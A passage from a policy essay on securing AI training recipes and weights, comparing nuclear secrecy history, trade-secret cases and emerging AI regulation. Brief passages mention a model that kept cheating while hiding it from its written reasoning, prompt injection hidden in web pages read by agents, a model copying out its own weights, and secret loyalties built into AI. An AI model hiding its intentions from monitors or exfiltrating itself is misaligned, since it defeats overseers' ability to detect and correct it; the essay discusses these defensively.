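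Researchers also change employers, often because the new employer wants what they have learned. In a dispute about hardware, OpenAI said 400 people had left Apple to join it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). California, where many leading developers are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Non-disclosure agreements still apply there, but it is hard to separate a former employer's secrets from a researcher's own skill.

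### The idea and the details that make it work

The general idea of rewarding a model for solving maths problems correctly fits in one sentence. To make it work, a team has to find out which problems to use, how hard they should be, how to keep the model from exploiting errors in the marking, and when to end training. The team learns these details by running experiments, many of which fail.

Other people often find the general idea independently. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the recipe secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, with a paper describing how it had trained the model and which approaches had failed. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is imperfect evidence of independent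 discovery, because OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distillation, and the announcement of o1 had already revealed that the approach worked.

### The withheld fission papers

Nuclear physicists faced the same problem in 1939, soon after the discovery of fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, asked colleagues in several countries not to publish measurements of the neutrons that fission releases, because the results would show whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the Americans then did the same. About a hundred papers on fission had appeared by the end of the year.

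A second attempt in 1940 went better. The American physicist Gregory Breit set up a voluntary scheme in which journals sent papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay any that might have military uses. One delayed paper, by Louis Turner, suggested turning ordinary uranium into a new element that could fuel a chain reaction. He submitted it in May 1940, and it was published in 1946.

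This didn't keep the idea from Germany, where Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed much the same route in July 1940. Withholding a measurement may have mattered more. Enrico Fermi's group in New York had found that very pure graphite slows neutrons without absorbing too many, and Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish. In 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite that probably contained impurities and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much Bothe's result mattered, because another German physicist had pointed out the effect of impurities and the army also considered cost. Still, the Germans rediscovered the idea within weeks and seem to have had much more trouble getting the graphite measurement right.

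In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that well-known Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded from this that they must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

AI developers that want to withhold results would therefore do better to leave out details than to stop publishing on a whole subject. They would also find it harder to agree to do this than the physicists did. Breit had to persuade a few journals and a fairly small field, whereas AI researchers can post a paper online the day they finish it. But only a few companies can run the largest experiments, so an agreement limited to results from those experiments would need far fewer members.

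### Compartments in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, applied a strict need-to-know rule. Tens of thousands of people worked on enriching uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and most of them learned what their work was for only when they heard about Hiroshima. A spy in an ordinary job there could have revealed only a small part of the project.

The same rule made the plant dangerous. In a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that Oak Ridge staff stored uranium in solution without knowing that water slows neutrons, which lets a smaller amount of uranium start a chain reaction. Like the ventilation engineer at the invented power station, they couldn't ask for this information because they didn't know it existed. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had to send Feynman to explain it to them before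 there was an accident.

Feynman also supervised technicians who did calculations for the bomb on IBM machines without knowing their purpose. They completed three problems in nine months. After the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, got permission to tell them the purpose, they completed nine in three months, nine times as fast. But they had also reorganised the work, and Feynman was recounting this as an anecdote thirty years later, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much secrecy had slowed the work.

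Oppenheimer insisted that scientists at Los Alamos should be able to discuss their work freely. This openness probably helped them when their first design for a plutonium bomb failed in 1944 and they had to switch to another. But it also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with clearance and a real need to know, spy for the Soviet Union. He gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design.

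An AI developer's central research group would resemble Los Alamos in that its members would need to know the whole training recipe. Compartments can reduce the number of people able to leak the whole recipe, but they can't stop a leak by a dishonest person who needs all of it for their work. The developer should keep this group small and vet its members more thoroughly than other staff.

### The Nth Country Experiment

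By 1964 five countries had tested nuclear weapons or were about to, and the Livermore weapons laboratory in California wanted to know how easily another country could design one. It gave the task to physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. They could use only public sources. When they needed an experiment, they described it on paper, and the laboratory's experts told them what result it would have given.

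The physicists chose a plutonium bomb because it was harder to design than a uranium one. They finished the design in 1967, after about three person-years of work. They later recalled the experts telling them that the bomb would have exploded with a force on the scale of Hiroshima.

The experiment did not show that two people could build a bomb. Nobody built the bomb they designed, and the physicists could assume they had the plutonium. They already knew such a bomb was possible, and the experts' answers may have saved them from many mistakes that a real country would have had to find through explosive tests.

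This is evidence that keeping an AI idea secret usually gains little more than time. The hypothetical experiments correspond to training runs, which an AI team has to pay for. The team can test many ideas on a few chips, but a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one. The findings most worth protecting are therefore those that only a full-scale run can produce.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

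Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets. The secrets covered Google's chips and network cards and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They concerned how to build the machine that trains a model, which is closely related to a training recipe.

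Google had many of the controls that the IAEA recommends. According to the original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (US Department of Justice, 2024), the company logged file transfers, monitored data leaving its network and limited these secrets to staff whose work related to them. Ding was one of those staff. Prosecutors said that from May 2022 he copied material into the notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He moved more than 500 files over about a year without anyone noticing.

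Google noticed a new upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later Google learned, from a tip according to The Wire China, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Investigators only then went back through his activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China.

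The logs already contained the evidence, so anyone who catches an employee making one improper transfer should check the employee's earlier transfers the same day and not accept a signed statement instead.

In August 2026 the judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned seven convictions for economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that he did so because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria upheld the seven trade-secret convictions, and on 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison. He ordered Ding to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

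The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, as well as MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor, and three affiliates. MiraclePlus denies investing in him, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

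Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If that is fair, Google's controls failed for a year against a weak opponent, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably do better.

Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google's employees and contractors could see many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury didn't accept this defence. But American law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so a developer that lets everyone read its training recipe may lose some legal protection.

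### xAI's case against OpenAI

In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had agreed to join OpenAI. xAI said it had found from security logs that he had copied confidential files. A month later it also sued OpenAI, claiming that eight departing employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other secrets, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she let xAI try again.

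Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains that the second version rested on a single talk. xAI alleged that Li had revealed how it trained Grok 4, including its reinforcement learning techniques, in a recruiting presentation to OpenAI. Such techniques are part of a training recipe in the strict sense.

Lin dismissed this version on 15 June 2026 and did not let xAI file another. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI's engineers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. Even if Li had revealed some, merely hearing them would not have broken the federal law, which requires a company to actively acquire a secret. Blumberg reported in July, in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*, that xAI planned to appeal and that OpenAI wanted more than $1 million for its legal costs.

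The court did not decide whether Li had revealed anything. But if an employee describes a recipe in a job interview, the old employer may have no case against the company that heard it. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that, in lawyers' view, AI companies are turning to trade secret suits because they have few other ways to protect their technology.

The imaginary developer could instead pay departing researchers to stay at home for six months, where the law allows it. Open-weight models catch up within months, so much of what the researchers remember would be out of date by the time they started a new job. This would be expensive and might deter some good candidates, so the developer should probably limit it to people who know the full recipe.

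### Need-to-know rules for a team of 200

Suppose the developer has 200 researchers and engineers and first has to decide which parts of the recipe need compartments. The American government faced a similar choice in 1945, when it decided what to include in the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project. One test for including a fact was whether 15 competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. The developer could ask whether 15 outside researchers with a modest number of chips could discover a given part of the recipe in three months. If they could, the developer could share that part with the whole team.

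For everything else, the access rules might look like this:

| Group | People | What they see | What they don't normally see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 12 | The full recipe, including failed experiments | Nothing withheld |
| Data | 40 | Data sources, filters and related experiments | Model settings and rewards |
| Model design | 30 | Model structure, training settings and small-scale results | Data sources and exact mixture |
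| Later training | 40 | Rewards and practice tasks that shape the model's behaviour | How the company built the basic model |
| Computing | 50 | Chip use, speeds and faults | Research results and reasons for settings |
| Safety and testing | 28 | The model, its data, all rewards and known faults | Methods that only save computing power |

The core group is the research director, the heads of the other groups, the engineers who start and repair full-scale runs, and two safety researchers. Being senior isn't enough to join. An adviser who doesn't make decisions about the full recipe should get a summary instead.

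A little information would still leak between compartments. Computing staff can infer some settings from the memory a program uses, and friends in different groups will talk about their work. The rules can still stop one unhappy employee from downloading everything, as long as the software enforces them and the core group's notes aren't on a shared drive.

Ordinary requests between groups might take roughly 5% of the team's time. If each of the 188 people outside the core needs something from another group twice a month, they make 376 requests. If each request takes the person asking half a day and the person approving it 20 minutes, the total is about 204 of the team's 4,000 working days a month. The team would lose much more time if approvals took a week.

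Faults that involve more than one compartment would slow the work more. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022, the model's error rate jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions. The researchers found that particular batches of data caused a jump only when the model was in a particular state. In the invented team, the data group might find nothing wrong with such a batch, while the model designers found nothing wrong with their settings. If their cluster had 10,000 chips and cost $2 per chip per hour, each day they spent looking for the cause would waste $480,000.

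The core group should therefore be able to open the relevant compartments to a named repair team within an hour and close them again afterwards. It should also circulate a list of failed approaches, without the details, so that groups don't repeat each other's mistakes. Even with both rules, compartments would still prevent some ideas that two people would have had by comparing notes. This may be their greatest harm, and there is no good way to measure it.

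### AI agents with access to code and experiments

An AI agent that writes code and runs experiments can read all of the team's code in minutes. If every researcher's agent could do this, the compartments would restrict only humans. Each agent should have its own identity and log, and under least privilege it should not get all the permissions of the person who assigned the task. For example, a core member who asks an agent to tidy up a graph needs to give it the graph but not the training recipe.

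An agent's notes and saved conversations need the same protection as the material it has read. Otherwise, an agent that worked for the data group could later reveal the data mixture to a model designer. The simplest way to prevent this is to start a new session for each compartment and carry nothing over. If an agent must combine material from two compartments, only people with access to both should see its output until someone has reviewed it.

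Agents also read web pages and other people's code, where an attacker can hide instructions. An agent with access to secrets should therefore have no direct connection to the internet. If the agent runs on another company's model, each prompt may send the recipe to that company, so the developer should use a model on its own machines for this work.

The two-person rule needs a human in at least one of the two roles. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake or be deceived by the same trick, so requiring both to agree protects much less well than requiring two independent people to agree.

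Agents could also reduce how much the compartments slow research. The core group could let one closely monitored agent read everything and report only which batch of data conflicts with which setting. This might shorten the search for a fault like PaLM's. But anyone who took control of that agent would have the whole recipe, so it should run only when the core group needs it.

### Whether recipes deserve as much protection as weights

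Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that failing to protect algorithmic secrets was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive in advanced AI. He thought these secrets might matter more than the weights of that year's models, which he expected to become obsolete soon.

Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a six-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much computing power. The researchers' range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives factors from 2.3 down to 1.3. These are averages over the whole field, and a single breakthrough could be worth much more.

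A factor of 1.7 is worth a lot of money to a company with a large cluster, but a thief who takes the weights saves the entire cost of training. A government with enough chips might still prefer the recipe, because it can also help with the next model. A criminal group couldn't afford to use it. Aschenbrenner's argument is strong for the complete recipe of a model that is well ahead, but weak for any single idea that others are likely to find within a few months.

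Critics of secrecy say it slows safety research, and some parts of a recipe do have safety value. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers published an experiment in which they penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. Other developers needed to know this to avoid making the same mistake, and OpenAI gave away little by telling them.

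Much other safety research can use open-weight models without anyone's secrets. Secrecy does the most harm when a fault appears only in the newest models or depends on how a company trained them. The hypothetical team deals with this by showing its safety group all the rewards, but outside researchers would still lack them.

The second complaint is that secrecy can prevent scrutiny. In the Manhattan Project, secrecy meant to stop spies also kept out people who were supposed to supervise the government. In 1943, Senator Harry Truman was investigating waste in military spending and asked about the project's plant in Washington state, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman became vice-president in January 1945 and still received no full briefing until he had been president for almost two weeks.

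Companies can use commercial secrecy in a similar way. California requires AI developers to disclose what is in their training data, and xAI asked a court to block the law. A district court refused, and the state has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. A broad description of the data would be useful to the public and would help a rival much less than the filters and exact mixture would.

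Critics also worry that secrecy concentrates power. Publishing a recipe would do little to prevent this, because only organisations with huge clusters could follow it, and most of them are already powerful. Secrecy inside the company is a more serious problem. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a small group could build a secret loyalty to itself into an AI system. If only 12 people can see how the developer trains its model, the other 188 have little chance of noticing. The safety group should therefore be able to inspect any part of the recipe when it has a reason, including the methods it doesn't normally see, and the core group should not be able to refuse.

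### Partial release

The developer could keep the recipe unpublished and still let outside evaluators use its computers to read a description of the data, the full list of rewards and the reports of known faults. The evaluators would rarely need the settings that make training cheaper. If they found something odd, they could ask for a particular detail, and the developer would have to give a written reason if it refused.

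Other laboratories need less information, since a warning such as "penalising this kind of reasoning teaches the model to hide it" is useful without the code. OpenAI and Anthropic went a little further in 2025, when they tested each other's models and published the results, though neither had to hand over a training recipe. The tests could show how a rival's model behaved but not which part of its training was responsible, so they cannot replace evaluators who can see the rewards used in training.

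The developer could release more as the information loses its value to a thief. It might send a safety finding to other laboratories immediately, publish the general method after three months, and keep the full-scale settings secret until open-weight models have caught up. Someone outside the core group should set the dates in advance, because the core group can usually think of a reason to wait.

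An evaluator who works for several developers may learn the best parts of each one's training recipe, and evaluators change jobs too. An evaluation organisation should assign different staff to competing developers where it can, and keep their notes at the premises of the developer being evaluated.

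## Who makes the rules, inspects and punishes

So far, the imaginary AI developer has answered to no outside authority. It wrote its own classification levels, decided when to lower them and chose which outsiders could read its training recipe. If it quietly stopped doing this, it would mostly be breaking its own rules. The imaginary power station has less freedom, because its levels come from a national scheme and an inspector may arrive without notice to check whether staff follow it.

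### What the IAEA expects of a state

In its 2015 guide, the IAEA warns that protecting information separately at each facility will not be effective. Plants often use the same equipment, for instance, so a drawing stolen from a careless plant can help someone attack a careful one. The guide therefore gives the state several jobs:

- Give competent authorities the power to impose duties on anyone who holds sensitive information.
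- Run one national classification system, which no single plant or industry may devise for itself, and publish guidance on how nuclear topics fit into it.
- Pass laws that punish breaches.
- Make organisations report significant breaches, and punish those that don't.
- Inspect organisations from outside, set deadlines for fixing any faults and check that the fixes work.
- Keep a record of reported incidents and look for trends.

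Organisations have to investigate every incident themselves, however small, and the authority can then take further action.

The IAEA's October 2025 draft keeps this list and extends parts of it. The 2015 guide calls for penalties for unauthorised disclosure, and the draft adds unauthorised storage, modification and falsification, so someone who altered the calibration table would be as liable as someone who leaked the guard roster. The draft also lets the authority delegate, so a large power station that has shown it is competent could choose many of its own measures, while a small firm with a few radioactive sources might have to follow a fixed list.

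Some companies affect security without holding any secrets, such as the draft's example of a cloud company that computes on encrypted data it can't read. Such a company may fall outside direct regulation, but the state can still bind it through its contract with the plant. The state can also require foreign contractors to have a local office, so that someone is within its courts' jurisdiction.

Nobody has the same power over the state. The IAEA can send a team of foreign experts to review a country's physical protection, but only if the country invites it. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), a paper from an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats, counts more than 100 of these missions since 1996. A government that ignored a mission's advice would risk embarrassment but not a fine.

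### One breach from beginning to end

The eight-person firm that maintains the power station's alarms keeps a copy of the alarm chapter from the site security plan. At seven one morning, one of its technicians finds that someone has broken into his van and stolen his laptop, which has the chapter on it.

**Reporting.** The technician rings the firm's security contact within ten minutes. The contact would like to wait until lunchtime in case the laptop turns up, but she calls the plant immediately. The IAEA's 2015 guide rules out embarrassment as a reason for not reporting. The national law in this example gives the plant 24 hours to tell the regulator. The plant calls the regulator after two hours, when it still knows little, and promises an update that evening.

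To contain the damage, the plant blocks the technician's account, changes the alarm codes and posts an extra guard at the north fence. The computer manager also wants to erase the laptop remotely, but the police ask her to wait because its connection records might show where it is. Under the IAEA's draft, a response plan should cover both limiting the damage and preserving evidence, but the draft doesn't specify which comes first when they conflict. The manager copies the server's records, which takes ten minutes, then sends the command to erase the laptop.

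**Damage assessment.** The laptop's disk was encrypted, but the team finds from the records that at 2.14 a.m. someone used the laptop to log in to the plant's server with the correct password and opened 31 drawings. The technician admits that he kept the password on a sticker inside the lid. The team has to assume that the thief has read the alarm chapter and all 31 drawings. It also compares the drawings on the server with a trusted copy, in case the thief changed one, and finds no differences.

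This is a major incident by the IAEA's standards. It would have been a minor one if the technician had left the laptop in an unlocked van overnight and nobody had touched it. The regulator also warns two other plants that use the same alarms. It doesn't say which plant had the theft, since they don't need to know that to check their own systems.

**Correction.** The investigators ask why a technician had the chapter on his laptop. The plant's network was so slow that the firm's staff had downloaded the whole set of drawings every Monday for a year. The downloads were in the logs, but nobody had asked about them. The draft describes incidents like this, in which small events go unnoticed until they add up to something serious. If the plant only banned downloads, the staff would probably find another way around the slow network, so it blocks downloads and installs fast terminals in the workshop.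 It also moves two of the alarm cables shown in the drawings. The regulator sets a deadline for each change, and an inspector returns unannounced three months later.

The regulator still has to decide whom to punish. The technician broke the password rule, but he also reported the theft within ten minutes. If he lost his job for breaking the rule, his colleagues might spend a day searching for the next missing laptop before telling anyone. The IAEA wants penalties both for breaches and for failing to report them, and lets the state decide how large each should be. A sensible state would probably punish concealment much more heavily than carelessness.

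### Whether a state can classify what it doesn't own

A nuclear power station needs a licence to operate, so the state can make secrecy a condition of the licence. The state finds it much harder to control a dangerous idea that a private person has worked out with their own money, and most AI research begins that way.

Ordinary American classification doesn't extend that far. Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. They also can't classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. An official therefore couldn't classify the imaginary developer's training recipe just because it seemed dangerous, but could if the Pentagon had paid the developer to produce it.

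*Restricted Data*, a category in the Atomic Energy Act, has no such condition. It covers all information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials unless officials have released it. Lawyers call this "born secret" because, on the government's reading, an idea becomes Restricted Data the moment someone has it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document. Anyone who passes on Restricted Data in order to harm the United States can go to prison for life.

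The government has rarely used this power against private research. In one case, an Australian company, Silex Systems, had privately developed a method for enriching uranium with lasers, and the Energy Department classified parts of it in 2001. The decision caused little public conflict because the company could keep trying to commercialise the method under security controls.

#### The Progressive case

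*The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, had much less reason to cooperate. In 1979 it planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had no security clearance, had pieced the design together from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons.

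The magazine asked the Energy Department to check a draft for accuracy, and the government went to court to stop publication. It argued that the article contained Restricted Data and that it didn't matter where Morland had got the information. American courts very rarely forbid publication in advance, but in March Judge Robert Warren did so. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it could help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could contribute to a nuclear war, which would be worse than wrongly restricting some speech.

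The government's position then weakened when a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. It was there because officials had declassified it by mistake. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the article's information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

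Because the case ended before the appeals court ruled, nobody knows whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when it applies to a private citizen using public sources. The case also shows how hard the rule is to enforce. The injunction delayed publication by about six months and made the article famous. Morland had worked out secret information by combining public sources, as a reader of the three harmless notices could do with the power station, and once he had shown that it was possible, other people tried it too.

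#### Secret patents

Under the *Invention Secrecy Act* of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency objects, the patent office can order the inventor to keep the invention secret and can withhold the patent. An inventor who disobeys risks up to two years in prison. The order lasts for a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. More than 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Inventors can claim compensation.

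Officials have used these orders on private computer science. In 1978 George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and received a secrecy order. He protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order later that year.

The act would do little to control AI research, because it depends on someone applying for a patent. Developers usually keep their training recipes secret. A published patent would reveal the method to rivals, so developers are least likely to apply for patents on their most valuable recipes.

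AI has no equivalent of Restricted Data, and creating one would take an act of Congress. Existing law may still cover some model outputs. If a model produced a new bomb design for a private user, the design would presumably be classified from the moment it was created, under the government's reading of the law, even if no official knew it existed.

### The AI rules that now exist

#### The European Union

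The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says they may use other methods instead, and that the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

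Under the code, each developer sets a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it means to stop, then chooses measures to match. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says these measures include protection against network intruders and insiders, and protection for unreleased weights. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The imaginary developer lowered the classification of its old weights for much the same reason.

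The developer also has to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The developer may remove passages from the public summary to protect security or commercial secrets, but not from the AI Office's copy, unless a national security law requires it. That copy can contain research secrets, because the developer has to describe new model designs that save computing power, or training techniques that make it easier to spread training across several sites, if they change the risks from AI in an important way. The AI Office will therefore hold valuable information from many competing developers in one place. A spy might find it easier to break into the regulator than into each company, so the regulator's computers need strict protection.

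#### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies more on public disclosure. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state sets no minimum level of protection. A developer could be fined for delivering SL3 after promising RAND's SL4, but might not be fined for much weaker protection if that was all it had promised.

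New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's law but adds a dedicated office within the state's financial regulator and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois lawmakers have considered a frontier AI bill, SB 315. These state laws may not last in their present form, because a December 2025 executive order requires the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

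#### The American export rule

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that treated the weights of the most advanced closed models as a controlled export. Companies would have needed a licence to send them to most countries. The rule exempted weights that were already public, and those of closed models less powerful than the best public one.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The rule would have stopped a developer from sending its weights to a careless partner abroad, but it would have done much less to stop hackers, because it relied on exporters applying for licences.

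#### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on advanced AI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press and other news outlets. None of these promises specifically requires them to protect weights or research. An auditor could choose to examine security, but nobody can take a company to court for breaking the accord.

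#### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is covered | What they must protect | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Models and their physical infrastructure | AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; code voluntary |
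| California SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Unreleased weights, as described in their own framework | Attorney general, after a suspected violation | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies as in California | Much the same as in California | New office in the financial regulator; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
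| US export rule | Exporters of closed weights trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Weights sent abroad | Commerce Department | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine | Abandoned May 2025 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | No specific duty for weights or research | Outside auditor and board committee | None | Voluntary |

A single theft shows how much the rules differ. Suppose a foreign spy copies the imaginary developer's new weights and, as far as anyone knows, does nothing with them for a month. If the developer has signed the EU code, it must tell the AI Office within five days of finding out, send updates at least every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The same rules apply if the model copies its own weights out.

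California counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so the developer would apparently not have to report it yet. New York's deadline is 72 hours, but its law is modelled on California's and probably has the same gap. This is a serious weakness because a warning would be most useful in the first month. In the alarm example, the regulator warned two other plants on the first day, long before anyone could have been hurt.

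These regimes also lack several of the IAEA's other functions. None has a public body that decides which AI information is sensitive, or how sensitive. Most protect weights but have no separate requirement for the training recipe, although trade secret law gives the owner some protection. The Commission can demand information and examine models, but no regime in the table provides for routine inspections like those at a nuclear plant. Sellafield Ltd's conviction for not carrying out security tests depended on a security plan that the regulator had approved, whereas California's developers write their own frameworks without state approval.

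### The case for a public authority

A company whose model weights are stolen suffers only part of the resulting harm. If criminals use the stolen model to shut down hospitals, patients suffer because the company chose to save money on security. An authority wouldn't have the same motive to limit security spending, and because it has no products to sell, it could judge more fairly than the developer which secrets are dangerous.

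An AI authority would also know things that developers don't. Intelligence agencies may learn which foreign groups are trying to steal weights and how. A nuclear regulator uses this kind of knowledge to set the design basis threat, and an AI authority could do the same for developers. It could also make developers consistent about what they keep secret, since one company can currently spend millions hiding a technique that another describes at a conference.

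Some proposals go much further than creating a regulator. Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the American government would end up running the most advanced AI research, with the core researchers working in secure buildings. The investor Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as the government had once done with areas of physics. Classifying that mathematics would be a very broad measure, because students all over the world already learn most of it.

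A workable version would need to be far narrower. The authority might classify only the weights and full-scale recipes of models that had crossed a defined threshold for dangerous abilities. Each decision could expire after six months unless the authority justified renewing it to an independent panel. The developer could appeal, and claim compensation if the order stopped it from selling a product.

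### The objections

In 1971 the US Supreme Court refused, on free-speech grounds, to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met the heavy burden needed to block publication. A researcher who wanted to publish a training method could rely on that decision. Protection for weights is less certain. An appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to hear the case again. People can read and discuss source code, but hardly anyone learns anything by reading a model's weights, which can run to a trillion numbers. A rule against transferring weights would therefore probably be easier to defend than a ban on publishing a paper about them.

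**Overclassification.** In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told Congress that perhaps half of classification decisions were excessive. An AI authority's officials would have the same reason to classify too much as the power station's classifiers. Their mistakes would do more harm, because AI researchers build on one another's results every week, while a plant can run well even if its guard roster stays Secret for too long. Automatic expiry would help, as long as renewing an order took more effort than letting it lapse.

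Classification could make it illegal for a company to share safety problems that it is already reluctant to share. Outside evaluators would need security clearances, which a government that disliked their findings could delay or refuse. Classification would also shut out many AI researchers, because foreign citizens generally can't get American clearances. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. A strict scheme could force some of the best researchers to leave and work for a competitor.

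Safeguards Information, the American category for nuclear plant security details, avoids part of this problem because its readers don't need a full clearance. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power over model weights and cluster security plans, with the same duty to keep restrictions to a minimum. Safeguards Information seems a better starting point than Restricted Data because it covers a limited amount of private information and doesn't restrict general scientific ideas.

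**Conflict between states.** The IAEA's advice works partly because most governments want to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and one country's good security rarely threatens another. NTI warns that this picture is already out of date because states now attack nuclear plants and energy networks. In AI, a rival state is the most capable thief that developers have to plan for. It is hard to imagine the United States and China inviting each other's experts to review how their laboratories guard model weights.

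Allies could have trouble as well. If the United States classified a training recipe, an American company might have to delete the recipe from its report to the European AI Office, which the code allows when national security law requires it. Europe would then regulate the model without information that the code was designed to provide. The United States and the European Union could sign an agreement to protect each other's AI secrets, as countries already do for nuclear ones, but they would first have to agree on what counts as secret.

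Even rivals such as the United States and China share an interest in keeping criminal groups from getting model weights that could be used to attack power grids anywhere. The two governments could agree to warn each other when such weights are stolen. A warning would reveal the theft but not how the laboratory's defences work. Even this limited disclosure would be difficult if each government suspected the other of the theft.
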